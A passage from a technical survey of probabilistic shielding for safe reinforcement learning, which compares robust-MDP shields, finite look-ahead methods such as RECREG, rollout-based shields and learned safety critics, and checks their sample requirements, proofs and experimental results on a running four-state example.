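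The proof requires a very large $m$. For the four-state example, with a precision of 0.01 and a confidence of 95%, the formula requires the algorithm to try an action about 9 × 10¹⁸ times before it first updates that action's bounds. Brázdil and colleagues ran experiments only with the algorithm that knows the probabilities. They noted that a version of that algorithm gives bounds with a stated confidence if a program can repeatedly sample any action in any state. The newer methods based on ranges are closer to this version.

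Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that, without any prior knowledge of the transition probabilities, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for reaching a target after finitely many samples. Knowing the smallest nonzero transition probability is enough to make this guarantee possible.

In the running example, suppose that Goal, which looks absorbing, actually leads to Fall with a probability of one in a million at each step. The chance of seeing this transition in 10,000 samples at Goal is only about 1%, but an agent that never chooses to leave Goal will eventually fall with probability 1. Over three steps, the transition adds at most about three in a million to the risk, so a short-horizon bound is less sensitive to unobserved transitions.

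The simplest assumption is that the designer knows the transition graph, for example that "short" can lead only to Goal or Edge. Without this knowledge, a safe alternative is to count all unexplained probability as failure. Palasamudram and colleagues do this by using only the lower end of each range and assigning the value 1 to the remaining probability. With 100 samples per pair and the same $\eta$, "short" leads to Goal with probability at least 0.541 and to Edge with probability at least 0.141, which leaves 0.319 to count as failure. Its two-step bound is then 0.369, compared with 0.165 when the graph is known. With 10,000 samples, the bound rises only from 0.068 to 0.093.

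*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives another way to handle an unknown graph, using the smallest nonzero transition probability $p_{\min}$. If the lower ends of the ranges for the next states seen so far add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$, there isn't enough probability left for another transition. In the example, with $p_{\min}=0.1$ and the error divided over all 32 combinations of state, action and next state, ruling out a third outcome with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 1,430 samples of "long".

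The confidence level doesn't cover mistakes in either kind of knowledge, because neither comes from the data. If the graph omits a real transition, or a real transition has a probability below the stated minimum, the true MDP may lie outside the sets however many samples the program collects. The environment must also stay the same between sampling and use.

### Data collected before training

The method in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) samples transitions from a simulator that can start from any state and take any action. It draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair and computes the ranges with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact distribution of the counts. It then finds an inductive bound for the robust MDP and builds a shield with a violation budget, as in the method for known dynamics. The only change is that the expected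 next budget must not exceed the current budget for any distribution in $\mathcal P(s,a)$.

This shield is sound for the robust MDP, meaning that every policy it permits keeps the risk of a whole run within the threshold in every model consistent with the data. If the bound is exact for the robust MDP, the shield is also optimal, at least when it tracks the full state. That is, for every policy that meets the threshold in all those models, the shield permits one that earns at least as much reward.

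But the shield blocks a policy that is safe in the true MDP if the policy is unsafe in another model that the data still allow. This loss shrinks as the ranges narrow. The paper proves an upper bound on the loss, but one version of the bound depends on how long a run can take to reach a permanently safe or unsafe state. The paper's general formula for that time grows exponentially with the number of states, so for a large model the proof gives little idea of how many samples are enough.

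The experiments used two versions each of the media-streaming, colour-bomb and Pac-Man tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples per pair and an overall confidence of 95%. They compared four shields: one with the true probabilities, one that treated observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and two robust ones, one given the graph and one not. The shield based on frequencies used the method of *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

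With small and moderate samples, agents under the shield based on frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety. An observed frequency is too low about as often as it is too high, and an agent seeking reward will tend to find the actions whose risk the shield underestimates. The robust shields met the required level whenever the program could build them. With too few samples it sometimes couldn't, as in the version of Pac-Man with slippery movement, because even the lowest worst-case risk at the initial state exceeded the threshold. As the samples increased, the rewards under the robust shields approached those under the shield with the true probabilities.

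The safety measurements are coarse because each came from 15 episodes and the researchers repeated each experiment with only three random seeds. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a failure. Tests this small can detect a shield that fails often, as the frequency-based one did, but for small thresholds the case for the robust shields depends almost entirely on the proof.

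Galesloot and colleagues (May 2026) address the case where no simulator is available and a policy must be learned from a fixed log of past runs, as in offline reinforcement learning. An older policy, the baseline, produced the log, and the task is to find a better policy without further interaction. Existing methods copy the baseline wherever the log contains too few examples of an action, so they keep any dangerous behavior the baseline has. The new method builds an interval MDP from the log, assuming a known graph, and computes the worst-case probability that the agent enters an unsafe state or never reaches a target. It removes actions for which this probability is too high, both from the baseline and from the actions available to the new policy.

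The shield checks one action at a time and ignores past risk, so it doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. The proof shows only that each permitted action has an acceptable continuation, with 90% confidence in the experiments. The theorem also assumes that every state has a permitted action, and in states without one, the shield falls back to the actions closest to the threshold.

The researchers tested shielded and unshielded versions of two offline methods on four benchmarks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The shielded versions did better with small datasets, but the two versions usually performed similarly as the datasets grew. On Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid with holes in the ice, the shielded methods with little data learned to avoid the holes but not to reach the goal, while the unshielded ones learned neither. In Pac-Man, the largest benchmark, the worst 1% of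 runs with the shield scored higher than the average run without it at every dataset size.

The statistical guarantee probably contributed little to these gains. The Pac-Man model has about 118,000 states and four actions, and the threshold was 0.01. With the error divided over at least 472,000 transitions, an action that might lead straight to a ghost needs about 80,000 samples before Hoeffding's inequality can bound the probability of that outcome below 0.01, even if the outcome never occurs in the log. A small dataset can't contain that many samples for many actions. Most of the gains probably came from the known graph and the fallback, which can both be useful without proving that the risk is below the threshold.

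### Data collected during training

Both methods above leave open how to collect the data safely. The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) has neither a log nor a simulator that can start in any state. It is given the graph and learns the transition probabilities while the agent trains. By default, it recomputes the probability ranges and the shield every 1,000 episodes, with a horizon of 100 steps and a threshold of 0.05.

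A worst-case shield blocks untried actions as well as those that have proved dangerous, so it can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would loosen it. In the four-state example, "long" has a true two-step risk of 0.02, but with 100 samples per pair its bound is 0.259 × 0.359 = 0.093. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks "long" until there are about 400 samples per pair, which the agent may never collect if it can take only permitted actions.

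The researchers therefore also tested an optimistic shield, which uses the most favorable distribution in each set instead of the adversary's choice. In their example, the data show that an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the application's limit is 20%. The worst-case shield blocks the action because 30% is above the limit, while the optimistic shield allows it because 10% is below.

The optimistic estimate is a lower bound on the true risk, so a dangerous action can pass when there isn't enough data to rule it out. With 100 samples per pair, the optimistic two-step risk of "short" is 0.141 × 0.041, or about 0.006, so the action passes a threshold of 0.05 although its true risk is 0.06. The shield starts to block it only after about 5,800 samples per pair. The advantage is that an untried action nearly always passes, so the agent can try it and improve the estimates where they are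 weakest.

A second way to collect data on blocked actions is to have the agent choose at random from all actions, including those the shield would block, in 5% of steps. When the researchers restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. But when the random choices bypass the shield, the guarantee no longer holds during training. In a 20-step episode, the probability that the agent makes at least one such random choice is about 64%.

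The worst-case shield didn't always lead to safer final policies. In the aircraft task, where the agent has to avoid another plane, the agent found a mediocre route early and collected most of its data there. The ranges along this route narrowed while those elsewhere stayed wide, so the route looked safer than alternatives that may have been better. With the default settings, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, compared with 4.5% for a grid with a predator, 3.6% for a grid with sinkholes, 3.9% for a task near a gravity well, and 0% for a choice between two roads. The 8.3% doesn't contradict any theorem, because the shield doesn't account for past risk and mostly used its fallback in the aircraft task.

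The default settings also don't provide an upper bound with a stated confidence. They use linearly updating intervals, which start from a range the designer chooses and narrow as data arrive. These intervals converge to the true transition probabilities if the agent tries every action often enough, but the probability that they contain the true values after a given number of samples is unknown. Intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality guarantee a minimum for that probability, but in the experiments they needed more data and sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

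Recomputing the ranges weakens even that guarantee. If each of ten successive shields has 95% confidence, the probability that at least one is invalid could be as high as 50%. The actual probability is probably lower because successive shields share most of their data. A designer who wants one guarantee for all of training has to divide the total error probability among the updates as well.

Palasamudram and colleagues provide a suitable schedule, although they use it to prove that learning eventually succeeds. They allow an error of $1/2^k$ at stage $k$, so the errors have a finite sum over infinitely many stages. Multiplying each error by $\delta$ keeps the total at or below $\delta$. In the four-state example, the tenth update would then use an error of 0.05/1,024, which would make its ranges about 54% wider than those of a single calculation with the same data.

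Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the number of samples is fixed in advance, but during training, the number of times the agent tries an action depends on what happened earlier, including which actions the shield blocked. The designer can correct for this by requiring the ranges to hold for every possible sample count at once, which makes them wider again. The simulator-based method avoids the problem because its sample size is fixed before it starts.

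More frequent updates didn't reliably help in practice either. With the shield updated every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft task and from 4.0% to 9.7% in the predator task. Near the gravity well, the share fell from 8.2% to zero, but the average reward also fell, from 12.9 to −2.3.

### How much of the caution is necessary

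Worst-case bounds can block too many actions when samples are scarce. This is a common objection to them, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a typical limitation of robust methods. In its experiments, the problem largely disappeared with more data. In the running example, the two-step bound for "short" also tightens, from almost three times the true risk at 100 samples per pair to about 14% above it at 10,000.

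Some of the excess comes from the choice of inequality. Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the fact that observed frequencies vary less when the true probability is close to 0 or 1, as most safety-critical probabilities are. Suppose an action has never led to an unsafe state in 100 tries, and the allowed error is 1.25%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.159 on the probability of failure, while the Clopper–Pearson method gives 0.049. Lowering the bound to 0.01 takes about 25,400 tries without a failure with Hoeffding's inequality and 505 with Clopper–Pearson. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and acknowledge that other methods may give tighter ranges.

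The number of samples needed also rises steeply as the threshold approaches the lowest achievable risk, which is 0.079 in the long run at Start. With Hoeffding ranges, a shield for the whole run is possible only after about 3,300 samples per pair at a threshold of 0.10, about 11,200 at 0.09, and about 1.2 million at 0.08. This caution is mostly justified, because the designer needs enough data to distinguish an achievable threshold from one that no policy can meet.

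In a model with 100,000 states and four actions, 20,000 samples per state-action pair amount to eight billion transitions. A fast simulator may be able to produce that many, but a physical robot can't, and many of the samples would involve deliberately taking dangerous actions.

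## Finite look-ahead on an estimated model

A shield built from probability ranges accounts for every model consistent with the data. A simpler method computes the risk over the next $H$ steps as if a single model, usually the observed frequencies, were correct. This estimate can be lower than the true risk. It becomes an upper bound if the designer adds a margin at least as large as the largest possible error.

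### How large the margin has to be

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. If "short" leads to Edge with probability 0.3 and the model's estimate is 0.28, the distance is 0.02.

Suppose this distance is at most $d$ for every state and action. Fix a policy, and let $r_k$ be its true $k$-step risk and $\hat r_k$ its risk in the model. For an action $a$ in a safe state $s$,

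$$
\hat r_k(s,a)-r_k(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl(\hat r_{k-1}(s')-r_{k-1}(s')\bigr)+\sum_{s'}\bigl(\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr)\,r_{k-1}(s').
$$

The first sum is an average of the errors with one step fewer. The second is at most $d$ in size, because every risk lies between 0 and 1. With no steps left there is no error, and each step adds at most $d$, so

$$
\bigl|\hat r_H(s,a)-r_H(s,a)\bigr|\le H\,d .
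$$

If no policy's risk changes by more than $Hd$, then neither does the lowest risk, so the same margin works for the minimum.

For a horizon of 10 steps and a margin of 0.01, $d$ can be at most 0.001. The margin cannot be much smaller in general. For example, if every step carries a 0.001 chance of failure that is missing from the model, the model's ten-step risk is 0, while the true risk is $1-0.999^{10}=0.00996$.

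In many models, however, the margin is much larger than necessary. Suppose that in the four-state example "short" led to Edge in 28% of samples and "recover" led to Fall in 17%, so both frequencies are within 0.03 of the true probabilities. The estimated two-step risk of "short" is 0.28 × 0.17 = 0.048, which is below a threshold of 0.05, although the true risk is 0.06. Adding the margin of 2 × 0.03 gives a valid bound of 0.108. A worst-case calculation that instead adds 0.03 to each frequency gives 0.31 × 0.20 = 0.062. The first bound is looser because the margin includes the full error at every step, even though most runs never reach Edge.

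### A backup policy and a finite horizon

Goodall and Belardinelli use this margin in RECREG, which trains a task policy to maximize reward alongside the backup policy. The backup policy acts instead whenever the task policy proposes an action that would be too risky even if the backup policy took over afterwards.

The backup policy learns from a cost of 1 for entering an unsafe state. Standard reinforcement learning discounts later costs, which would favor policies that only postpone a failure. With a discount factor of 0.7, for example, the policy with the lowest cost in the four-state example takes "long" and "recover", even though it is certain to fall. RECREG therefore applies no discount before a failure, so the policy with the lowest cost also has the lowest long-run risk.

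The task policy also has to learn from refusals, or it may keep proposing a rewarding action that the shield keeps refusing. RECREG gives every refused action a value of 0 and requires all rewards to be non-negative, so a refused action never has a higher value than a permitted one.

The run-level guarantee concerns long-run risk, but a look-ahead covers only $H$ steps. Goodall and Belardinelli connect the two by assuming that if an action's long-run risk reaches the threshold, its risk within some known finite horizon does too. Their example is a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop and so will hit it within a bounded time.

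The assumption is less natural where danger builds up slowly. Suppose the backup policy in the four-state example takes "short" and "recover". The risk of taking "long" once and then following it depends on the horizon:

| Steps | Risk of "long", then the backup policy |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.092 |
| 7 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.097 |
| no limit | 0.0974 |

With a threshold of 0.095, a five-step look-ahead allows "long" even though its long-run risk is too high, while a seven-step look-ahead rules it out. In a finite model with a fixed backup policy, some finite horizon is enough unless an action's long-run risk exactly equals the threshold. But finding that horizon requires knowledge of the dynamics that the designer may not have.

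Goodall and Belardinelli suggest either raising the horizon until the agent is safe enough or setting it to the distance from the initial state to a violation in the automaton that tracks the rule. The second method can fail badly because, for the rule "never enter Fall", it gives a horizon of one step, and every action at Start has a one-step risk of zero.

### The exact, model-based and model-free modes

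RECREG has three modes. In exact mode, the designer knows the transition probabilities, and a program computes the safest backup policy and its risks before training starts.

In model-based mode, the program estimates the probabilities from counts and computes the $H$-step risk on the estimated model. It allows an action only if the estimate is at most the threshold minus a margin $\varepsilon'$. The proof requires every estimated distribution to be within $\varepsilon'/H$ of the true one. The appendix gives a sufficient number of visits to each state-action pair. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and an error probability of $\delta$, it is

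$$
n\ \ge\ \frac{2}{d^2}\,\ln\frac{|S||A|\,(2^{|S|}-2)}{\delta},\qquad d=\frac{\varepsilon'}{H}.
$$

For a horizon of 10, a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this requires about 15 million visits per state-action pair in the four-state example. A grid with 400 states and five actions requires about 576 million per pair, or more than a trillion in total. If the designer knows that each action has at most five possible outcomes, the requirement falls to about 28 million per pair. Doubling the horizon or halving the margin quadruples these numbers.

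The proof also wrongly bounds the model error by $\varepsilon'/2$. When $\varepsilon'$ is 0.01, the missing hazard of 0.001 per step gives an error of 0.00996. The proof averages the distribution of states over the whole horizon, but the risk of having failed depends on the distribution at the end, where the error is largest. If the program computes the risk on the estimated model exactly, the full margin $\varepsilon'$ still covers the error. If it uses simulated runs, it needs half of the margin for sampling error, and the total error can reach about 0.015 instead of 0.01. Halving $d$ fixes the proof but requires four times as many visits.

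In model-free mode, the program doesn't estimate transition probabilities. It keeps a table of risks for each number of steps left and updates each table from the one for one fewer step, using the backup policy's action. These tables converge to the true finite-horizon risks if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. After any finite number of visits, the estimates have no margin or confidence level, so the shield can approve a dangerous action early in training.

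Both learning modes also share the data-collection problem of worst-case shields, because their theorems need data on every action, including those the shield refuses.

### Thresholds that sum to the limit

To limit the risk of a whole run, RECREG gives step $t$ its own threshold $\varepsilon_t$, with all the thresholds adding up to at most $\varepsilon$, the limit for the run. Equal thresholds are enough for an episode of fixed length. For a run of unlimited length, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest

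$$
\varepsilon_t=\frac{6\,\varepsilon}{\pi^2(t+1)^2}.
$$

With a limit of 0.10, this allows 0.061 at the first step, 0.015 at the second and 0.0006 at the tenth.

Their theorem states that the whole run then fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$ if the backup policy's own risk from the initial state is below $\varepsilon$. This is false as stated, because the proof leaves out the backup policy's initial risk whenever the task policy acts later.

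A two-step run is enough to show the problem. Let the limit be 0.10 and both thresholds 0.05. At the first step, the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 0.50, and the shield refuses it. The backup policy's action fails with probability 0.09 and otherwise leads to a state where the backup policy has no risk. There the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 0.04, which passes. Every condition of the theorem holds, but the run fails with probability

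$$
0.09+0.91\times 0.04=0.1264 .
$$

The proof focuses on the last step where the task policy acts and assumes that the earlier thresholds cover every failure before that step. But no threshold covers a step where the backup policy acts after a refusal.

A corrected bound follows from tracking the backup policy's risk, $v(s)$, which is 1 at unsafe states. When the backup policy acts, the average of $v$ at the next state equals its current value. When the shield allows a task action at step $t$, the average of $v$ at the next state is below $\varepsilon_t$, so it rises by less than $\varepsilon_t$. Over the whole run,

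$$
\text{risk of the run}\ \le\ v(s_0)+\sum_t \varepsilon_t .
$$

The designer should therefore subtract the backup policy's initial risk from the limit before dividing the rest among the thresholds. In the two-step run this leaves 0.01 for the thresholds, so the shield blocks the second action and the risk stays at 0.09. The original theorem holds if the backup policy starts with no risk, or if the first proposed action always passes, since the average of $v$ is then below $\varepsilon_0$ after one step.

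Summable thresholds are hard to use where some risk is unavoidable. At Start, even the safest action has a long-run risk of 0.079. With a limit of 0.10, this risk exceeds the first threshold of the series above, and it exceeds every threshold when the limit is split evenly into 0.01 per step over a ten-step episode. The task policy is therefore never followed at Start, even though the limit would allow one use of "long".

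Goodall and Belardinelli recognise that equal thresholds are too strict and describe a looser rule for practical use. The agent starts with the whole limit as its budget. After each step, the program subtracts only the immediate probability of a violation and rescales the remainder for the runs that have had no violation.

The guarantee doesn't hold under this looser rule. In the four-state example with a limit of 0.10, "long" has a risk of 0.097, so it passes. Because "long" can't lead directly to Fall, the budget stays at 0.10 and "long" passes again, as it did under a fixed threshold. The thresholds add up to far more than 0.10, so even the corrected theorem wouldn't apply.

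### How RECREG performed

Goodall and Belardinelli compared exact mode with the budget-carrying shield of *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* on four tasks, averaging the last 100 training episodes of ten runs. Exact mode earned more reward on all four. Each shield missed the required safety level on one task. Exact mode had 95.1% safe episodes in media streaming, where 96% was required, and the budget-carrying shield had 98.5% in a colour-bomb task, where 99% was required. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference in reward to the harder learning problem under the budget-carrying shield, where the agent must choose a budget for every possible next state.

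The learning modes did less well. Across nine tasks, the average safety of the model-based mode reached the required level in five, and so did that of the model-free mode. All the shortfalls were in tasks that required 99%. Some were within the measurement error, but the small Pac-Man task shows a real difference between the modes:

| Method | Average reward | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| RECREG, exact | 0.995 | 99.7% |
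| RECREG, model-based | 0.063 | 98.4% |
| RECREG, model-free | 0.912 | 89.4% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.485 | 97.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.978 | 89.1% |
| Q-learning with no safety method | 0.989 | 39.6% |

With known dynamics, RECREG was safe and earned almost the full reward. Without them, it either was less safe or earned less reward. The model-free mode did about as well here as PPO-Lagrangian, which has no shield.

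RECREG had a clearer advantage in the first bridge task. Both of its learning modes crossed the bridge in at least 99.7% of episodes, while the three methods that build a cost limit into training earned no reward. But Q-learning with a fixed penalty for violations did as well as RECREG. The experiments support separating the two policies as a practical design. They don't confirm the 99% guarantees in the learning modes, because they didn't show that the data met the conditions those guarantees require.

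### Simulated runs

Exact calculation on the estimated model becomes impractical when the model has too many states. The program can instead simulate many runs, called rollouts, and count how many reach an unsafe state. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) developed this approach for Atari games, where the agent sees only the screen. The rollouts come from a world model, which is a learned simulator of the environment. The paper uses DreamerV3, a neural network that learns a compact description of the game and predicts how it will change.

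Rollouts introduce a sampling error on top of the model error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of unsafe rollouts is within $\eta$ of the model's risk with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of rollouts is at least

$$
m=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\eta^2}.
$$

Estimating the probability of reaching an unsafe state to within 0.05 at 99% confidence takes about 1,060 rollouts, and estimating it to within 0.005 takes about 106,000. The shield has to repeat this for every proposed action. More rollouts reduce the sampling error but not the error in the model, because they all come from the same model.

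The 2023 method simulates the proposed action followed by the task policy, whereas RECREG simulates the backup policy after the first action. The 2023 method therefore rejects an action if the task policy is likely to fail afterwards, even if a timely switch to the backup policy would prevent the failure. After rejecting an action, it uses the backup policy without checking that policy's actions.

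The shield looks 30 steps ahead with a threshold of 0.10 and a margin of 0.09. It samples 512 rollouts and allows an action if at most five (1%) are unsafe. The proof reserves half the margin for sampling error, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives only about 75% confidence. An exact binomial calculation gives a much tighter bound, since five unsafe rollouts out of 512 imply a risk under the model below about 0.026 with 99% confidence. That leaves more than 0.07 of the threshold for model error.

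The version of RECREG for image-based tasks also uses 512 rollouts and allows up to five failures, but its threshold is 0.01. Five failures are consistent with a model risk of more than twice that threshold. The appendix's formula would require about 106,000 rollouts for the stated margin and confidence. Alternatively, the shield could allow an action only if none of the 512 rollouts fails, which limits the model risk to about 0.009 with 99% confidence.

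Model error is the harder problem. The 2023 proof requires the model's one-step predictions to be within 0.09/30 = 0.003 of the truth at every state. It contains the same halving mistake as RECREG's proof, so even at this accuracy, model error can use up almost the whole margin. For a small model with known states, visit counts can establish the required accuracy. When the agent observes images, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that accurate predictions of the network's internal state imply equally accurate predictions of the game's true state, provided that the internal state captures everything relevant in the agent's history. Training pushes the network to capture this information, but a low average prediction error during training does not show that every state meets the accuracy requirement, and rare dangerous states contribute little to the average.

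The look-ahead also approximates the cost beyond its 15-step rollouts with two learned functions. The program uses the smaller of their two estimates so that the shield doesn't become too cautious. An upper bound would require the larger estimate and a proof that at least one of the two is no lower than the true cost.

In the experiments, the shield greatly reduced violations in some games but not in all. Each agent trained for ten million interactions:

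| Game | Violations, DreamerV3 alone | Violations, with shield | Violations, with cost penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 |

The best scores with the shield were about the same as without it or higher, perhaps because a violation in these games usually also hurts the score. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be chance. In Enduro, two agents with no safety method and no world model had fewer violations than the shielded agent.

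RECREG's image-based version gave similar results in later tests with five runs per method. Under the 30-step surfacing rule in Seaquest, DreamerV3 alone had 17.9 violations per 10,000 steps, the 2023 shield had 2.0 and RECREG had 2.5. RECREG earned slightly more reward, but the differences between the two shields were within measurement error. Both shields roughly doubled training time. In a robot-navigation task with episodes of 1,000 steps, RECREG reduced the violation rate from 5.6% to 0.5%. However, a threshold of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps, and a probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem gives no limit on the risk of a violation during an episode.

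### A margin from Bayesian beliefs

The margin $Hd$ treats all model errors as equally harmful. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate how uncertainty about each transition affects the risk of a particular action. Their method assumes that the agent can see which nearby states are unsafe, and it estimates risk only as far ahead as the agent can see.

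The method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses beliefs about the transition probabilities before any data arrive. For each state and action, this is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number $\alpha_j$ for each possible next state $j$. Every time the agent reaches state $j$, the program adds 1 to $\alpha_j$. If the numbers sum to $\alpha_0$, the updated belief, or posterior, has

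$$
\text{mean}=\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_0},\qquad
\text{variance}=\frac{\alpha_j(\alpha_0-\alpha_j)}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1)} .
$$

The variance falls as data accumulate. The program uses the means to find the actions that seem safest over the next few steps and to estimate the risk, $\bar r$. It then approximates the variance of the risk, $V$, by calculating how much a small change in each transition probability would change the risk.

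Cantelli's inequality turns these two numbers into a cautious estimate. It limits how much probability any distribution with a given mean and variance can have far above its mean. For a confidence level $C$, the estimate is

$$
\Phi=\bar r+\sqrt{\frac{V\,C}{1-C}} .
$$

If $\bar r$ and $V$ were the exact mean and variance of the belief, the risk would be at most $\Phi$ with probability at least $C$ under that belief.

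Suppose the agent in the four-state example starts with $\alpha_j=1$ for both outcomes of each action. It tries "short" 98 times and lands on Edge 29 times, then tries "recover" 98 times and falls 19 times. The posterior means are 0.3 and 0.2, so the estimated two-step risk of "short" is 0.06. The variances of the two probabilities are about 0.00208 and 0.00158, which gives

$$
V\approx 0.2^2\times 0.00208+0.3^2\times 0.00158\approx 0.000226 .
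$$

At 95% confidence, $\Phi$ is 0.06 + 4.36 × 0.015, or about 0.125. The Hoeffding ranges with 100 samples per pair gave 0.165, but they cover the true probabilities for all states and actions together in at least 95% of possible data sets, whatever those probabilities are. The Bayesian figure of 0.125 applies to only one action and depends on the prior.

Mitta and colleagues call their bound approximate, and it is not a guaranteed upper bound even if the prior is right. The calculation of $V$ omits terms that can matter when data are scarce. In the example above, it underestimates the variance by one seventh when there are no data. The estimated mean risk can also be too low if a dangerous path uses the same uncertain transition twice. If the risk is $p^2$ and every value of $p$ is equally likely, the average risk is 1/3, but squaring the average of $p$ gives 1/4. They prove that the estimate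 approaches the true risk as the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often, but this result does not bound the error after a given number of visits.

The method also reduces its margin over time to encourage exploration. The confidence level $C$ falls towards 0 as the agent returns to a state, so $\Phi$ falls towards the plain estimate $\bar r$. Because $C$ depends on visits to the state, not on how often the agent has tried the action, a rarely tried action can receive little extra caution in a familiar state.

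Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a bridge task with the same grid size and the same 4% chance of slipping as the earlier ones. The agent looked two steps ahead. The table shows averages over ten agents, each with five available actions:

| Prior | Threshold | Episodes | Falls | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.33 | 500 | 54.2 | 404.3 |
| Uninformative | 0.01 | 1,500 | 417.9 | 506.0 |
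| Weakly informative | 0.01 | 500 | 0.5 | 384.6 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 14.4 | 407.4 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 1.1 | 421.3 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | none | 1,500 | 990.5 | 414.6 |

With the uninformative prior, the stricter threshold raised the rate of falls from 11% to 28% of episodes. The agent estimated that every action near the water was too risky, so it chose the one with the lowest estimated risk. In one state, it picked "stay" at random, nothing bad happened, and it kept choosing "stay" until it slipped.

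The weakly informative prior led to far fewer falls than the accurate prior at the same threshold. It put the chance of slipping in a particular wrong direction at 6.25% instead of the true 1%, so the agent kept further from the water. A prior that underestimated slipping could have led to more falls.

In a Pac-Man task, the agent was caught in 77 of 311 episodes with a two-step horizon and in 68 of 275 with a three-step horizon. Both shares are about 25% because the researchers stopped training once more than 75% of all episodes had succeeded. The agent with the longer horizon reached that point 36 episodes sooner, but the researchers trained only one agent for each setting. They point out that a longer horizon raises every risk estimate, so a lower threshold might have had the same effect.

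## Model-free bounds: learned safety critics and policy ratios

Nearly every method described so far needs a model of the environment, either given or estimated from data. A robot arm with continuous positions and speeds may never visit the same state twice, so a program can't count how often each action leads to each next state. Model-free methods don't use transition probabilities. Most of them, like RECREG's model-free mode, train a safety critic, a function that estimates the probability of failure after a given action in a given state.

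### How a critic learns, and why it can be too low

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn the long-run risk of a fixed policy from the same backward recursion that gives the exact risk when the model is known. A critic $Q$ can learn from this recursion without a model because every next state the agent observes is a sample from the unknown distribution. When the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and lands in $s'$, the program sets a target $y$. The target is 1 if $s'$ is unsafe and 0 if the run has ended safely. Otherwise it is the critic's own estimate for the action the policy takes next. The program then moves the old estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the target:

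$$
Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ Q(s,a)+\eta\,\bigl(y-Q(s,a)\bigr).
$$

Suppose all estimates in the four-state example start at 0 and $\eta=0.1$. The first fall after "recover" raises the estimate for "recover" to 0.1. The estimate for "short" stays at 0 until the agent next takes "short" and lands on Edge, when it rises to 0.01. Both estimates are then well below the true long-run risks, which are 0.263 for "recover" and 0.079 for "short" if the agent always takes these two actions.

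More data would fix that example, but data on failures are scarce. "Recover" leads directly to Fall with probability 0.2, yet the agent has an 11% chance of trying it ten times without falling. If an action fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 tries is 37%.

A second cause is function approximation. A neural network shares its weights among all states, so an update at one state also changes the estimates at others. As an extreme example, suppose a critic must give Start and Edge the same risk estimate. An agent that always takes "short" and "recover" visits Start about 77% of the time and Edge 23%. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is then 0.121, which is too high at Start and less than half the true risk at Edge. Training gives more weight to the states the agent visits most, which in a reasonably safe run are rarely the dangerous ones.

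The third cause is taking a minimum over noisy estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true risk of 0.10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is not:

| First estimate | Second estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
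| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the lower estimate averages 0.075. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages almost exactly 0.05. A critic that learns the lowest achievable risk uses this minimum as its target, so the error spreads to earlier states. A critic for a fixed policy has no minimum in its target, but a shield that picks the action with the lowest estimate still selects actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

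### Raising the estimates on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train the critic to overestimate. They adapted conservative Q-learning, a method that deliberately underestimates reward so that an agent doesn't trust actions missing from its data, and reversed the sign. Their critic minimises

$$
w\Bigl(-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\,[Q(s,a)]+\mathbb E_{a\sim\text{data}}\,[Q(s,a)]\Bigr)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\bigl[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\bigr],
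$$

where the states come from the stored data. The last term is the ordinary error. The extra term, with weight $w$, rewards high estimates for actions the current policy would choose and low estimates for actions in the data.

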